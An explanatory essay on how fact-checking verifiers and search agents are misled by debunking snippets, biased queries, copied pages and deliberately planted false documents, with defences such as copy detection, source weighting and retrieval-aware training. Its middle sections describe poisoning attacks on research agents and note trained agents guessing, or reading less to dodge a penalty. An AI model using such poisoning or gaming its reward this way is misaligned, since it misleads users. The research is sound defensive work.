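A debunking page has to repeat a myth to correct it, so a query in the myth's words often finds the page. This is the main way such a query can still lead to a correct verdict. Glockner and colleagues measured how much a verifier could rely on such pages by training BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from search snippets without the claims themselves. It predicted the right rating for 59% of the claims whose search results revealed a verdict and for 23% of the others.

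One snippet in MultiFC came from the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction and concerned a woman whom Google Earth had supposedly found on a desert island. It included "The story is a hoax", followed by a headline in capitals about Google Earth finding her. If the search engine had started the snippet a few words later, only the false story would have remained. VeriScore doesn't open the page, so even an excellent judging model would have seen only text that supported the claim.

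Another snippet, from Pinterest, contained the words "Fake news reports that", followed by the story that the singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. A careless judge could overlook "fake news" and read the rest as a news report. A stronger model would be less likely to make that mistake, but it couldn't see a warning that the snippet left out. Glockner and colleagues showed the benefit of debunking pages but did not count how often a verifier misreads one as support for the claim.

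### Evidence chosen before the model answers

The verifiers described so far search after a model has written its answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched before training began, because searching for every new answer would have been slow. An answer receives their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), only if the verifier finds no conflict between the answer and the retrieved documents.

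The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. For each prompt, they searched Google using what they call "the ground-truth response", which was apparently the chatbot's original answer. They saved up to ten web pages per prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three. They had used GPT-4.1 to select answers with checkable facts, but those facts could still be wrong.

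During training, a program cut the saved pages into passages of up to 512 tokens and used BM25 to pick the eight that best matched the new answer. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole answer with those passages.

If the chatbot's answer had included the Einstein myth, the query would have favoured pages that repeat it, and the program would have saved them. An answer with the myth would then agree with the saved pages, while one that mentioned Einstein's top marks could contradict them and lose the reward. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt on each of up to four passes, so the same pages could affect the rewards of up to 32 answers.

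One wrong sentence probably influences this search less than it would a claim-by-claim search, because the query also contained the rest of the answer. Pages about Einstein's schooldays in general might include the correct marks. But even if the original answer was correct, the saved pages may contain nothing about a detail that the policy invents and the chatbot never mentioned.

Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the saved pages may not cover everything, but expect them to reveal contradictions in most incorrect answers. They tested different KL penalties and reward designs, but not what happens when the original answer is wrong. Searching with the user's question rather than the chatbot's answer would keep the chatbot's errors out of the query, though it might miss pages about details that only the answer mentions.

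### Neutral queries and searches for refutation

A verifier could make the same change for single claims. Instead of searching for "Einstein failed mathematics at school", it could search for "Einstein school mathematics marks", which doesn't presuppose the answer, or for "Einstein did not fail mathematics", to look for a refutation.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested this idea with HerO, a fact-checking system. HerO has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then uses that article to search a fixed collection of documents. For 500 AVeriTeC claims, they had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides, then compared the resulting verdicts with those of the original system.

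The wording changed the evidence much more than it changed the verdicts. Searches using the supporting and refuting articles returned sets of documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.42, meaning that 42% of the documents in either set were in both. Supporting articles raised the share of claims marked "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4%, while refuting articles left it at 28.4% and balanced ones lowered it to 28.2%. Accuracy on AVeriTeC's own measure was 0.518 for the original system, 0.522 with balanced articles, 0.49 with refuting ones and 0.48 with supporting ones.

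Neutral wording made almost no difference in this experiment, and asking for refutation made the system slightly less accurate. But these totals could hide claims that changed in opposite directions. Llama also refused to write at least some of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, which weakened that condition. And because the collection was fixed, the experiment couldn't show how a query affects which pages a live search engine returns from the whole web.

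Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's beliefs shape their search terms, and that the narrow results then give them little reason to change their minds. Prompting people to correct for this had limited success, but they updated their beliefs more when the researchers altered a search engine and a chatbot to give broader results. A verifier might also benefit more from broader evidence than from an instruction to stay open-minded, but the experiments did not test verifiers.

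ToE goes further and includes the search for counter-evidence in what the agent can do. At each step, the agent chooses one of eight actions:

- search the general web
- search for counter-evidence
- search arXiv for academic papers
- search Wikipedia
- search social media
- search fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes
- search Reddit discussions
- stop

After a short warm-up with fixed rules, the agent learns through GRPO which action to choose. Each search returns at most three results, and the verifier keeps at most ten documents for each claim or part of a claim.

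Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each group of sources. They report percentages that exactly fit a set of 30 claims described in their paper (12 true, 12 false and 6 uncertain). The table assumes they used this set and converts the percentages into numbers of correct verdicts.

| Available searches | True claims (of 12) | False claims (of 12) | Uncertain claims (of 6) | All (of 30) |
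|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 9 | 4 | 24 |
| No counter-evidence search | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| No academic papers | 9 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| No Wikipedia or PolitiFact | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| No social media or Reddit | 8 | 10 | 1 | 19 |

Removing counter-evidence search was the only change that made the verifier worse on false claims, as expected if that search helps catch false support. But the difference was only three claims, and removing academic papers apparently improved the result by one false claim, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

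ToE also scored highest on a set of false claims that the researchers designed to mislead verifiers. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it got 64% right, compared with 40% for the next best method. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it led by only 54% to 52%. Because all the claims were false, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

The concern that Glockner and colleagues raised about existing fact-checks also applies to ToE. Two of ToE's test collections contain only claims PolitiFact has already rated, and the misleading set is based on one of those collections. If the agent finds PolitiFact's article on a claim, it can give the right verdict even if it could not refute a new claim.

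A search for counter-evidence would also have found no denial of the shark claim before the first fact-check. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a fact-checking agent written guidance based on the skills of human experts. The guidance requires a search for counter-evidence but adds separate rules for cases where evidence is absent. Human fact-checkers can trace a claim to its source and examine it, but a sentence in a model's answer often has no source to examine. A verifier may therefore have to reject claims that lack good support even when nothing contradicts them, including some that are obscure but true.

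## When copies are counted as independent confirmation

A verifier that rejects poorly supported claims needs a way to measure support. The simplest is to count the pages that agree with the claim, which works when each author found the fact out separately. A copy, meaning a page that takes a claim from another page word for word or in paraphrase, adds no independent evidence. Hundreds of websites called the coati a Brazilian aardvark because one teenager had invented the name, and most of those pages were presumably copies.

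### What eight matching pages are worth

Suppose a claim in a model's answer has a 20% chance of being true before any search. A page on the subject has a 60% chance of asserting the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The search returns eight pages, and all eight assert the claim.

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Here the odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For one page the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. If all eight pages are independent, the odds double eight times:

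$$0.25 \times 2^8 = 64$$

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a chance of 64/65, or about 98%.

If the other seven pages are pure copies of the first, they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the first page changes the odds, raising them to 0.5, or a 33% chance.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that a later page copies the first one, and assume that it otherwise reports independently. Each later page then multiplies the odds by

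$$\frac{c + (1-c)\times 0.6}{c + (1-c)\times 0.3}$$

With $c = 0.9$, this is (0.9 + 0.06)/(0.9 + 0.03) = 0.96/0.93, or about 1.03. Seven such pages raise the odds from 0.5 to about 0.62, or a 38% chance.

| Probability that a later page copies the first | Factor for each later page | Chance that the claim is true after eight pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 38% |
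| 1 | 1.00 | 33% |

With $c = 0.9$, it takes about 150 later pages to match the effect of seven independent ones.

A page that covers the subject but omits the claim is much stronger evidence than a page that repeats it. It can't be a copy, so the probability of seeing it is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if it is false. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.57, which cancels the effect of about 17 pages that repeat the claim. But a search in the claim's own words favours pages that contain the claim, so a verifier will seldom see the pages that omit it.

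*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that report the same evidence, describes a shortcut that it credits to Wu (2026). If $m$ sources share an origin, each counts for only

$$\kappa_m = \frac{1}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

of a source, where $\rho$ measures how strongly they depend on each other. With $\rho = 0.9$, eight pages count as 8/7.3, or about 1.1 independent pages, which in this example gives a chance of 35%. ($\rho$ isn't the same thing as the probability of copying, so the answer need not be exactly 38%.) Under Wu's formula the total can never exceed $1/\rho$ sources, however many copies there are. In the copying example it can, because each new page still has a one-in-ten chance of being a fresh report.

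Neither formula helps a verifier that can't estimate how much the reports depend on one another. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that reports can agree because they come from independent observations of the same fact or because one report derives from another.

VeriScore's rule avoids this calculation, since one supporting result counts as much as ten. Copies can still harm such a verifier by filling all ten search results and crowding out a correction. They could harm ToE in two ways, because agreement between sources can also raise its reliability score.

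### Do language models discount repetition?

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) is an early study of what makes a web page persuasive to a model. Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models contentious questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A copy of a relevant page is just as relevant as the original, so a model that weighs pages this way is unlikely to discount the copy.

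*Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, EMNLP 2026) tested how copied claims affect deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. The agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support, according to the summary in *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). The paraphrasing probably matters, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models give much less weight to exact repetitions. The same paper found that models adopt an outside source's error more often when the error matches a wrong answer they already consider plausible, as a popular myth is likely to do.

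Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, separated the number of times a model encounters a piece of evidence from the number of studies behind it. They invented 800 claims about fictional things, so that no model could already know the answers, and kept 200 for the test. They arranged the evidence for each claim as a network in which a model could reach one observation by several paths, such as a result, a conclusion or a table entry. The model then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The conditions with five paths used identical wording and differed only in whether the paths led back to one study or five.

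| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, one path each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Only Qwen3-4B made the expected mistake of treating copies almost like independent studies. Its confidence rose 7.5 points when one study was repeated, and less than half a point more when the evidence came from five studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became less confident when one study appeared five times and more confident when there were five studies, which is at least the right order. Qwen3-8B still reported five sources when there was only one. So a model can miscount its sources without becoming more confident, and asking it how many independent sources it has may not show how it weighed them.

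Repetition had more effect when the evidence conflicted. Wang and colleagues gave the models one study for a claim and one against it, then added four more paths to the supporting study. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became about five points more confident in the claim, but neither changed its verdict. Qwen3-1.7B became 28 points more confident and chose "support" 69 points more often. A verifier that retrieved one debunking page and several copies of a myth would have similarly conflicting evidence.

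The four models also explored the network themselves, in at most six steps. Extra paths to the supporting study increased the share of steps that each model used on evidence it had already seen, by 6 to 39 points. The effect on accuracy was much less consistent: accuracy fell by 62 points for GPT-5-mini and rose by 30 for Qwen3-8B. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

Taking a vote among several verifiers may not help, because they may all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that shared an information feed and had to judge a rumour. The group still accepted the rumour more than half the time, whether by majority vote or after review by a judge that could see the original material.

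### How far a single false page can go

Extra copies matter less if one false page is already enough to cause the error. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of false pages that deep research agents could find in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* Their program, MisKnow-Agent, picks a false conclusion for a research task and writes documents to support it, each in the style of a particular kind of source. It produced 5,933 usable documents for 100 tasks. The researchers added some of these to the material available to two open-source research agents and ran each agent with three language models. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

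| False documents added | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the first document. Later documents would probably have added much more if the agents had treated them as independent, but the flat line doesn't show that the agents recognised a common origin. They may have accepted the false conclusion as soon as they read it, so that further documents could have little effect. By contrast, Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product from Google, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate then stayed between 50% and 56%.

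The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research sometimes displaces early errors. A verifier like VeriScore gives its verdict straight after a single search, so it is probably closer to the second case.

Five language models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked directly. The researchers kept only documents that all five models had flagged and sent the rest back for rewriting, which guaranteed a perfect detection rate. The rate therefore doesn't show how well verifiers, whose job is to check claims directly, would detect misleading documents.

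Telling the agents to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources helped somewhat. In one of the two agents, it lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. For the weakest of the three models, adoption was 62% with both defences, slightly higher than with either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

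In *DRNOISE* (2026), researchers went further and made sure the agent could find enough true evidence to refute the false page. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, including directories, certificates and delivery logs, lead to the same supplier, but no single record names it as the answer. The researchers added a short trade-magazine review that named a different supplier.

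Four models that did well on the 100 original tasks lost 66 to 88 percentage points of accuracy when the false page was present. Depending on the model, 73% to 98% of previously correct answers changed to the planted one.

In a single run with GPT-5.4, the agent got 81 tasks right without the false page and 12 with it. It switched to the planted answer on 68 of the 81. The agent retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false page. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the agent retrieved a complete chain of records in only 10 of the 68 runs where it switched.

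*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of this early stopping. Suppose refuting the false page takes $m$ further searches, and before each one the agent stops with probability $s$ and accepts the false answer. The chance that it ends up with the false answer is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If an agent needs five more searches and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it has a 67% chance of stopping too early, even if it would always answer correctly with the full evidence. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before the budget runs out.

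GPT-5.4 did much better when it was given all the relevant records and didn't have to search, answering 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false page. Replacing one chain of records with a page that stated the true answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 63. A verifier is therefore probably more likely to reject the Einstein myth if it finds an article denying the myth than if it has to piece the truth together from school records.

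### When copies hide the primary source

Yang and colleagues tested how copies affect agents that search. The agents searched a fixed collection of 21 million passages to answer questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times.

For each of 1,114 questions, the researchers had a language model write short pages that asserted the same wrong answer in different words. They added one, three or eight of these pages to the collection and kept the article with the right answer. They then measured deference, the share of questions that an agent answered correctly without the added pages but answered with the planted wrong answer when the pages were present.

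One question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person is William Randolph Hearst, and his Wikipedia article gives 1887. The eight false pages gave 1890. Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning, searched for Flannery, got three of the false pages, and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

With eight copies, deference was between 58% and 73% across five general-purpose models and seven agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. A single copy overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers in the four systems the researchers examined most closely. Larger models did no better. With eight copies, deference was 61% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for the one with 32 billion.

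Eight copies of the right answer had the opposite effect, raising accuracy in the four systems from 17–26% to 48–57%. The true and false copies differed only in the answer, so the agents apparently followed whichever answer the copies contained.

The researchers then separated the runs in which the agent had retrieved the primary source, here the article with the right answer, from those in which it had not. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and for two versions they trained. One received a reward only when its answer exactly matched the known answer, and the other also received a penalty for wrong answers.

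| Agent | False copies | Retrieved the primary source | Deference if it did | Deference if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact-match training | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Exact-match training | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Training with a penalty | 1 | 65.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| Training with a penalty | 8 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

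With eight copies, deference was between 25% and 34% when the agent had the primary source and between 70% and 85% when it didn't. Among agents with the source, eight copies were hardly more persuasive than one. The copies did harm mostly by filling the top search results and causing agents to stop searching early.

Overall deference for Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 45% with one copy to 62% with eight. If the agent had still found the primary source 52.6% of the time with eight copies, and everything else in its row had stayed the same, deference would have been 49%. By this rough calculation, crowding out the primary source accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

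This probably overstates the benefit of finding the primary source, because the questions on which an agent finds it despite eight copies are likely to be easier in other ways too. Yang and colleagues also forced Search-R1 to search at least three times before answering and blocked passages it had already retrieved. It then retrieved the primary source in 29.5% of runs, up from 14%, but deference fell only from 64% to 56%. The agent often used its extra searches to look up the false answer, and sometimes accepted that answer even after it had retrieved the true one.

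Exact-match training usually made agents a little more deferential. Search-R1's deference rate was about five points higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from, and two repeats of its training recipe gave rates of 63% and 69%. But the same kind of training lowered deference from 70.0% to 66.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The training also made agents much less likely to admit that they had no answer. When the researchers deleted the primary source, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of the time before training and between 3% and 14% after only 100 steps. An exact-match reward gives zero for both wrong answers and declining, so guessing never scores lower than declining and occasionally scores higher.

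These agents answered Wikipedia questions that had known answers, whereas a web verifier starts with a claim and has to accept or reject it, so the results apply to web verifiers only by analogy. VeriScore retrieves ten results instead of three, but it searches only once, so it can't follow a lead from Flannery to Hearst. If copies fill its results, it can't search again for the primary source.

### Detecting and removing copies

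Researchers who combine data from many websites, a task they call truth discovery, faced this problem long before it arose with language models. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed how to detect copying from the data alone. Their main insight was that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths.

Suppose two sites list birth dates, each is wrong 10% of the time, and there are 50 equally likely wrong dates for each person. If the sites are independent, they will give the same wrong date with probability 0.1 × 0.1/50, or 0.0002. If the second site copies the first, that probability is 0.1, which is 500 times as high. They will agree on the right date with probability 0.81 if they are independent and 0.9 if the second copies the first, a ratio of only 1.1. One shared mistake can therefore raise the estimated probability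 of copying from 1% to 83%, while a shared correct date barely changes it. A program can then give less weight to the votes of sites that probably copy.

The method works best on sites that make many comparable statements, since one shared mistake could be a coincidence. A verifier checking a single claim has ten snippets and usually can't tell which are wrong. It could keep records of the many claims it checks during training and learn which sites tend to repeat each other's errors. Popular myths would still be a problem, because two bloggers who both grew up believing that Einstein failed mathematics can make the same mistake without either copying the other. If everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the ratio of 500 in the example falls to 10.

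Other defences try to recognise copies by their text. Near-duplicate removal keeps one of several nearly identical pages. The provenance gate that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested in *Evidence Laundering* merges pages with the same underlying structure. Yang and colleagues report that it reduced the effect of copies in that study. TrustRAG groups retrieved passages by similarity and discards groups that look planted. MADAM-RAG has several agents debate the retrieved documents. Using Qwen2.5-7B and eight false copies, Yang and colleagues compared these four defences against a prompt warning and EchoSpec, their own training method.

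| Defence | Deference | Retrieved the primary source | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Provenance gate | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

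(The last two columns cover all the questions, including those that the agent couldn't answer even without copies, so the agents found the primary source less often here than in the previous table.)

The warning, near-duplicate removal and the provenance gate made no useful difference. The false pages were paraphrases with no common template, so a filter that relies on similar wording or structure would have missed many of them. If all three passages repeat the false answer, even a perfect filter of this kind would leave one false passage and no primary source.

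In the example with eight pages, recognising all the copies lowers the chance that the claim is true from 98% to 33%, the same as if the verifier had seen only the first page. If the verifier also finds a primary source that contradicts the claim, and such a source would turn up with probability 0.9 if the claim were false and 0.02 if it were true, the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of 45 and the chance drops to about 1%. A verifier that found the primary source but still counted the eight pages as independent would end up at 59%, so it needs to recognise the copies as well as find the source.

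TrustRAG reduced deference more than EchoSpec, but agents using it gave the right answer only 9.4% of the time. In the Flannery example, it removed the false pages, which left nothing about Hearst's career, so the agent declined to answer. That is a failure for an agent that is supposed to find the year. But a verifier checking "Hearst entered publishing in 1890" would find no evidence and return "not supported", which is the right verdict. TrustRAG might therefore suit a verifier better than these scores suggest.

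Filtering out similar pages would also make fact checkers miss more truths. When there were eight copies of the right answer, TrustRAG cut the agent's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one set of questions and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. News sites constantly republish accurate agency reports, and a filter that discards every cluster of similar pages would discard those too.

Merging evidence works much better when the program knows where each piece comes from. Wang and colleagues tested this in *GraphEcho*, where every observation carries the name of its study. Qwen3-4B judged 43% of the claims correctly when it explored the network without help. Labelling each observation's origin and telling the model to count distinct origins made little difference, with accuracy at 42%. When a program merged all paths to the same study before the model started, accuracy rose to 83%. So if the origins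 of web pages were known, merging the copies would work better than asking the judging model to discount them. But web pages seldom say where they got a claim, and a source they do cite may have copied the claim from them, as happened with Wikipedia's citation for the Brazilian aardvark.

### Training an agent to look past the copies

Filters act on pages that the search has already returned. EchoSpec instead changes how the agent searches. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 questions and altered the document collection in five ways, each with a known correct response:

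- extra copies of the true article, which leave the answer unchanged
- copies of a false answer, which also leave it unchanged
- copies of the true answer, with the same text as the false ones
- an edited primary source, which changes the answer
- a deleted primary source, after which the agent should decline to answer

The agent can't learn to spot falsehoods by style, because the true and false copies share their wording. It also can't learn to distrust all repetition, since the repeated claim is sometimes true, so it has to find the primary source.

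Training started with examples because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and these models rarely searched beyond the first copies. The researchers told a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which articles led to the answer and had it search for them. They kept 3,582 runs in which each search followed from the question or from something the model had already read. They then removed the hints and trained the smaller model to imitate these runs.

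The agent is then trained with reinforcement learning. It receives 1 for a correct answer if it has retrieved the primary source, or for correctly declining to answer, and 0.25 for a correct answer without the source. It receives 0 for declining when there was an answer and loses $\lambda = 0.1$ for a wrong answer. It also receives a separate bonus for finding the primary source and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer.

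Suppose the agent has found the source and its answer is correct with probability $p$. Answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average, while declining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is about 9%, so the agent should still guess quite freely. A penalty of 1 would raise the threshold to 50%.

Standard GRPO would upset this balance, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty when a group contains only wrong answers and refusals. If two of six attempts decline and four are wrong, the refusals get +1.41 and the wrong answers −0.71, whether the penalty is 0.001 or 10. When Yang and colleagues trained this way, the agent soon declined to answer between 61% and 79% of answerable questions. They therefore subtracted the group average from each reward without dividing by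 the standard deviation.

After training, deference with eight copies was 29%, about half the earlier rate, and the agent found the primary source more than three times as often. Both stages were necessary, since deference was 69% without the examples and 47% without reinforcement learning. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own examples from the same hints, instead of using the larger model's, deference was about 52%.

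The trained agent was unreliable, answering correctly in only 17% of runs with eight false copies and 27% of runs with none. It declined to answer 38% of the time when the researchers deleted the primary source, less often than the untrained model, and 28% of the time when the source was available. On seven standard question sets without planted copies, it got 35% right, slightly less than Search-R1's 38%, although the answers it did give were right more often.

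Part of the improvement also depended on which model had written the copies. Qwen3-32B wrote the copies used in training. Deference was 19% on test questions with copies from the same model, but 39% with copies from Microsoft's Phi-4. The agent found the primary source almost equally often in both tests. The difference came mainly from runs in which it didn't find the source, where it was more likely to accept Phi-4's version than to decline.

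*GraphEcho* shows that an agent penalized for reading the same evidence twice can avoid the penalty by reading less. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reach correct verdicts, visit distinct sources and avoid sources it had already seen. After training, it repeated itself far less, and its accuracy on the invented claims rose by 41 points. But it also stopped earlier. When six independent sources were available, it visited about a third of them, compared with more than four fifths before training. Its accuracy on real scientific claims fell by almost four points.

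Neither training method would transfer directly to a web verifier. EchoSpec rewards the agent for finding the document that contains the right answer, so that document must be known for every training question. Usually nobody has identified such a document for the obscure claims in a long model-written answer, and for some claims there may not be one online.

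## Filtering and weighting evidence by source quality

Even when a verifier can't find the primary source for a claim, it can consider who published the pages it did find. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported the story, and the BBC contradicted it. Someone who knows both outlets would probably believe the BBC without knowing anything about Pogba.

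Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that AI agents need this kind of judgement, which historians call source criticism. He reasons that a page's wording reveals little about its truth, because even experts do no better than chance at spotting deception from wording alone, and language models can imitate a truthful style. Professional fact-checkers therefore look for other evidence and investigate the source, and he wants agents to do both.

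In one study, 19 language models were tested on 60 invented cases, including fake charities and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user. On average, the models included 89% of the documents. The figure fell to 39% when the model also saw a sentence refuting the document, to 15% when it saw a critical background check on the source, and to 5% when it saw both. The background check worked better than the refutation for every model.

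So models do act on warnings about sources. But the test used only misleading documents and accurate warnings, so it doesn't show how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject a true document.

### Lists of permitted and blocked sites

A program can filter search results by source quality before the judging model reads them. It checks each result's domain name against a blocklist and deletes pages from listed sites. A stricter program keeps only pages from a list of permitted sites. The judging model then applies its usual rule to the remaining pages.

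If all ten results for the Einstein myth come from blocked sites, the filter leaves no evidence and the verdict changes from "supported" to "not supported". The strongest argument for filtering is that it works even if nobody has written a rebuttal.

Deleting pages can also make a false claim look supported. Suppose a reputable newspaper repeats the myth in passing and a student's blog corrects it. With both pages, VeriScore's rule would reject the claim because the evidence conflicts. If the filter deletes the blog, the rule would accept it. The risk is greater with a reward based on contradictions, because deleting a page can remove a contradiction but can't add one unless the search fetches a replacement.

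Many websites have no quality rating, so a blocklist lets through new content farms and the personal site where Thomas Germain posted his hot-dog article. A list of permitted sites keeps these out, but it also excludes every other unrated site, including that of a local museum that may have the only accurate page on a minor official. When Amatya and colleagues allowed only a single Wikipedia article as evidence, most of the claims that web search had supported were no longer supported. A longer list would leave fewer claims unsupported, but claims about obscure details would still be the most likely to lose their evidence.

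Rating whole domains is also crude, because even respectable sites can carry pages that no editor has read. A list that permits a domain normally lets in every page on it.

### A weighted vote

A program can give low-rated pages less weight instead of deleting them. Suppose seven low-rated pages repeat the Einstein myth and two high-rated pages deny it. A simple majority vote accepts the myth by seven to two. If each low-rated page counts as 0.2 and each high-rated page as 1, the myth gets 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 votes against 2, and the program rejects it.

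If one of the seven pages is on a high-rated site, the myth gets 6 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 votes and beats the correct claim, which has 2. Reputable sites repeat errors, as the newspapers that printed "Brazilian aardvark" did. Lowering the weight of the other six pages to less than 1/6 would let the correct claim win. But if two of the seven pages were high-rated, even giving the other five a weight of zero would only produce a tie.

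VeriScore's rule would reject the myth in all these cases, because one contradiction is enough to reject a claim. A weighted vote can accept a true claim that a few low-quality pages dispute, but it can also accept a false claim that high-quality pages deny.

The weights should depend on how often each site is right. In a true-or-false question, a site that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A site that is right 61% of the time multiplies them by about 1.55, so five such sites together have the same effect. Weights of 1 and 0.2 therefore suit sites with accuracies of about 90% and 61%. The verdict alone doesn't show how close the vote was. If the odds start out even, the vote of 1.4 against 2 leaves a 21% chance that the myth is true, and the vote of 2.2 against 2 leaves a 61% chance.

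This calculation assumes the pages are independent. If the seven low-rated pages are copies of one another, together they should count for little more than 0.2 of a vote.

Unrated pages need a weight too. If all seven pages that repeat the myth are unrated, any default weight above 2/7 (about 0.29) gives the myth more total weight than the correction.

### Estimating a site's accuracy from its facts

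Human raters can't assess every website. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to estimate a site's accuracy from its content. They pointed out that signals such as links from other sites mostly measure popularity. They defined a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct.

Their method first extracts simple statements from web pages, each consisting of a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". It gives every site a starting accuracy, normally 0.8, and then alternates between two calculations:

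- It uses the current accuracies to calculate how probable each stated value is.
- It sets each site's new accuracy to the average probability of the values that the site states.

It repeats these steps until the estimates converge. Suppose three sites start with an accuracy of 0.8, and each property has one true value and ten equally likely false ones. Two sites give Obama's nationality as American and one gives it as Kenyan. By Bayes' rule, "American" has a probability of about 97% and "Kenyan" about 2%. If all three sites agree on three other facts, those facts are almost certain, so the dissenting site's accuracy falls to (3 + 0.02)/4, or about 0.76, while the other two rise to 0.99. The dissenting site therefore has less influence in the next round.

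The programs that extract statements from pages make far more mistakes than the pages do. In one illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read them and produce twelve statements for each answer. Dong and colleagues therefore added a separate estimate of whether a page really made each statement, so that a site wouldn't lose trust because a program had misread it.

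They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements and scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. To check the scores, they sampled 100 websites with estimated accuracies above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. They rejected the other 15 for trivial or irrelevant facts or extraction errors, not because the sites were wrong. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank (Google's link-based score) above 0.5, so the method found good sites that few others linked to. It also put 15 gossip sites in the bottom half for accuracy, although 14 of them were in the top 15% by PageRank.

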